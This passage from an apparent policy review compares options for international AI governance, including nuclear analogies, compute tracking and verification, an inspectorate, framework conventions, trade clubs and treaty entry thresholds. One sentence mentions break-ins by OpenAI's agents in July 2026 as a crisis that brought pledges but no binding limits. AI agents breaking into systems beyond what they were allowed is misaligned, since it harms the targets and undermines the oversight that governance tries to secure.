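| Could cause great harm but is easy to obtain | Genetic engineering |
| Poses little risk | The internet |

Vermeer advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption. The scheme is useful, but a single model can move from the first row to the second if the company that trained it publishes the weights. Training requires a large, expensive data centre, but many other people can run the model once its weights are public. Controls like those on nuclear technology would therefore have to work before publication.

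All of these comparisons are biased towards famous cases. Greenspon acknowledges "survivorship bias", since studying arrangements that worked reveals little about why others failed. Vermeer chose four technologies partly because influential people were already proposing them as models. Hoffman's team avoided this by searching for every study of treaties' effects, but that method still misses treaties that countries never signed, such as the Baruch Plan.

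### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single international organisation for AI with several smaller ones. A central body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work. It could also stop "forum shopping", in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. In the 1980s, for instance, rich countries moved much of their bargaining over patents and copyright from a UN agency to trade talks, where they had more leverage.

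But a central body can be slow, and strict rules make it hard to attract many members. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and it has.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for centralising AI governance around the UN. Chinese institutions and companies contributed heavily to it, though one of its two leaders was a Cambridge researcher. The paper draws lessons from the IAEA's inspections, the UN climate panel's scientific reviews, the World Health Organization's outbreak rules and the WTO's binding settlement of disputes.

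These institutions have well-known weaknesses. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A central body for AI would also need the support of the United States, which opposes global regulation of AI.

Greenspon prefers an arrangement with several levels, like the WTO's, in which all members accept minimum rules and smaller groups agree to go further. This would suit AI fairly well, because many governments could share definitions and incident reports while the few that host frontier developers negotiated limits among themselves. But activity in the wider group could hide a lack of progress in the smaller one.

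Matthijs Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, developed the case for working with many institutions in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He rejects the idea that AI's future is too uncertain or too inevitable for governments to shape, and argues that overlapping institutions can experiment and learn from one another. He is sceptical of bans on particular AI techniques, because most techniques have both harmless and harmful uses, and proposes focusing on what systems can do.

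In a review of the book, Chesterman objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do without explaining why those with power would do it. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. Governments control markets, infrastructure and key supplies, but may have little reason to use that power for a common goal. Chesterman, who worked on the UN's 2024 report on AI, cites its finding that only seven countries had joined all seven of the main AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

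Chesterman also argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war. The history of earlier technologies only partly supports this argument. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and the Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima. A crisis seems to make governments willing to negotiate without making them trust one another. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fit this pattern so far, since they were followed by pledges and an incident channel but no binding limits.

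### How well the nuclear analogy fits

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often reject the analogy because the technologies differ so much. Hatz argues that it can still be useful because nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. However, the review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and the people who wrote them were likely to find the comparison worthwhile.

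| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce input** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, which few factories make | Good |
| **Detectability** | Radiation, and traces that inspectors can swab | Large data centres are visible, but chips are not radioactive | Partial |
| **Copying** | Every bomb needs its own material | Copying a finished model costs very little | Poor |
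| **Ownership** | Governments controlled the early work | Private companies lead | Poor |
| **Commercial value** | Nobody sells bombs, though reactors have civilian uses | Companies sell the same model to millions of people | Poor |
| **Agreement on the danger** | Broad after Hiroshima | Governments and experts disagree | Poor |
| **Speed** | Plants take years to build | New models appear within months | Poor |

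The most important difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. Nuclear inspectors compare records with the material on site, so stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them and leave the originals in place. Even perfect accounting for chips would not reveal the theft.

AI is more like the chemical industry in that it is privately owned and commercially valuable, so governments have to inspect companies without exposing their trade secrets. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention show that this is possible. But nobody can test for everything a model might be able to do as reliably as an inspector can test a chemical sample for banned substances.

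Disagreement about the danger is a serious obstacle, but agreement would not be enough. In 1946 both superpowers knew what an atomic bomb could do, and each still wanted its own. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both were vulnerable to attack and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep dangerous AI from other countries before they agree to limit themselves.

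Some researchers borrow the idea of deterrence instead of inspection. Hatz describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage to their AI infrastructure would deter rival powers from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Recent attacks on Iran's nuclear sites ended most outside inspection there, which suggests that relying on such threats is risky. An attack on a data centre could also miss copies of the model stored elsewhere.

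### What inspectors could check

Most plans for verifying an AI agreement focus on computing power, because the largest training runs need many advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory to the user, checking who buys them, and building limits into the hardware. Several of its contributors want governments to be able to pause AI development, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. The paper mentions possible triggers of 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster of chips and 10²⁵ calculations for a training run.

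Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a cluster at the first trigger would need 100,000 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, it would take about 29 days to complete 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the American state laws. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal such a site.

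But they could not show what its chips were doing. The same cluster might be training a banned model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need reliable records, or devices that reported a chip's activity without revealing the company's secrets.

| What inspectors want to know | How they might check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Factory records and a register of owners | Smuggling, and chips sold before the register began |
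| Where the large data centres are | Satellites, electricity use, visits | Small or scattered sites |
| How large a training run is | Secure logs or limits built into chips | Most such tools are not mature |
| What a model can do | Tests with access to the model | Tests can miss dangerous abilities |
| Who has a published model | No practical method | Anyone can copy it |

Nuclear missile agreements offer one useful technique, which is to station inspectors at factories. Under the first START treaty, each side kept inspectors at certain of the other's factories around the clock to check every vehicle or container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Inspectors at a chip factory could similarly count the chips that left without seeing how they were designed or made. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because each can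 carry a serial number. But if the world had 10 million advanced chips and 1% went untracked, the missing chips would be enough for a 100,000-chip cluster.

More efficient training is a more basic problem. Suppose better methods cut the calculations needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ calculations would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴. About 3,700 of the same chips could then train it in 29 days using about 5 megawatts, which is much easier to hide. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could regularly lower the threshold, using tests that show when a model reaches a given ability with less computing power. But a lower threshold would cover more developers, including many doing harmless work.

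Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the point at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Governments would have to stop people from secretly acquiring such capacity, find any that already existed outside the system, and keep controlled capacity from leaving it. All three tasks become harder as training gets cheaper, so a limit on large training runs might work for several years rather than permanently.

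The technology for checking compliance with an agreement is also unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that most specific mechanisms are not yet mature. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that credible mechanisms already exist, but they concede that some, particularly changes to hardware, are not ready for use. Governments can develop these tools before they agree on any limits. Better tools could make an agreement easier to reach, as satellites that could count missile silos did for nuclear arms.

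### An inspectorate for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hatz finds that researchers often discuss this model but have many doubts about it. One is that the IAEA has difficulty with enforcement, which depends on the UN Security Council, where permanent members can veto action.

Security Council vetoes would be a bigger problem for AI than they have been for nuclear weapons. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, which host most frontier developers and each have a veto. The chemical weapons treaty is a better model for launching inspections because an accused government cannot block a challenge inspection alone, though no member is known to have requested one.

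The US-Russian treaties are another model, in which two roughly equal powers inspect each other. An AI version could begin with data centres that each government agreed to open. Those inspections would miss secret sites, as the IAEA's checks on declared material missed them in Iraq.

If many countries joined an inspectorate, they would also have to agree on who ran it. The IAEA's board has 35 seats, 13 of which go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. A similar board for AI could give the leading AI powers enough influence that they would be willing to take part, and fill the other seats by election so that the rest of the world was represented.

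### A framework convention

A framework convention would require much less of governments at first, because limits on AI would come only in later protocols. Governments quickly agreed on limits to protect the ozone layer, but members of the UN climate convention, which has existed since 1992, still struggle to agree on emissions cuts.

The difference depended more on the problem than on the form of treaty. Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but it has no substitute that would give customers the same benefits without the risk. A framework convention would therefore be most promising if governments had already identified a narrow danger they all wanted to avoid, such as AI that its developers cannot control.

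The voting rules of an AI convention would matter a great deal, because any limit it set on computing power would soon be out of date. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure avoids this problem, and the EU can update its AI threshold without passing a new law. A convention that needed consensus for every change would probably fall behind, but the leading AI powers may refuse to join one in which other members could outvote them.

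### A club with market access as the reward

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a scheme that would certify countries with adequate AI rules. To be certified, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A related plan, "Chips for Peace", would share AI's benefits among members and deny outsiders essential inputs such as chips. Both address a weakness Greenspon identified in AI agreements, which is that countries lose nothing by staying out.

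The ozone treaties and American aviation ratings suggest that such penalties can work. Hoffman's results also support them, though less strongly than they may seem to. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the success of trade treaties, but those treaties helped countries trade, which they already wanted to do, whereas a safety treaty with such penalties would restrict trade. The finding that enforcement helps other treaties is more relevant.

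Customs officers can recognise a refrigerator containing CFCs, but they would struggle to tell which AI had helped design a car or write a program. The Montreal Protocol's members had a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them. Greenspon adds that a company in a strict country could secretly buy AI services from a lax one. Restrictions on chips and large cloud contracts would be easier to enforce than restrictions on everything made with AI.

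A club would also have much more power over small countries than over its largest rival. If the United States and China each led a club, companies might face two sets of rules, and neither power would have to limit itself. Poorer countries could see a club of rich countries as a way for its members to preserve their lead, a complaint many have made about nuclear rules.

### A treaty that waits for others

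Governments could also sign a treaty that binds no one until enough countries have joined. This removes the fear of being the only one to slow down, and it helped players cooperate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. But getting enough countries to join can take time. The Maritime Labour Convention took six years to reach its minimum of 30 countries with a third of the world's shipping tonnage.

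For an AI treaty, a share of computing power would be a better condition for taking effect than a number of countries. Suppose the United States had 70% of the world's frontier computing power, China 20% and everyone else 10%. With a threshold of 75%, the treaty could bind the United States without China, because the United States and the other countries together would have 80%. A threshold of 85% would require both the United States and China to join.

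Such a rule also lets either power block the treaty by doing nothing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Nearly all countries have stopped nuclear tests anyway, so even a treaty not yet in force may strengthen a norm. But testing has declined partly because the nuclear powers already have weapons that work, whereas AI companies still expect large gains from the next model.

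Requiring a minimum number of members before a treaty takes effect also solves only the problem of going first. After that, each country could still gain by secretly training a stronger model while the others held back. The treaty would need a way to detect large training runs, and a penalty that the other members would be willing to impose on the United States or China.
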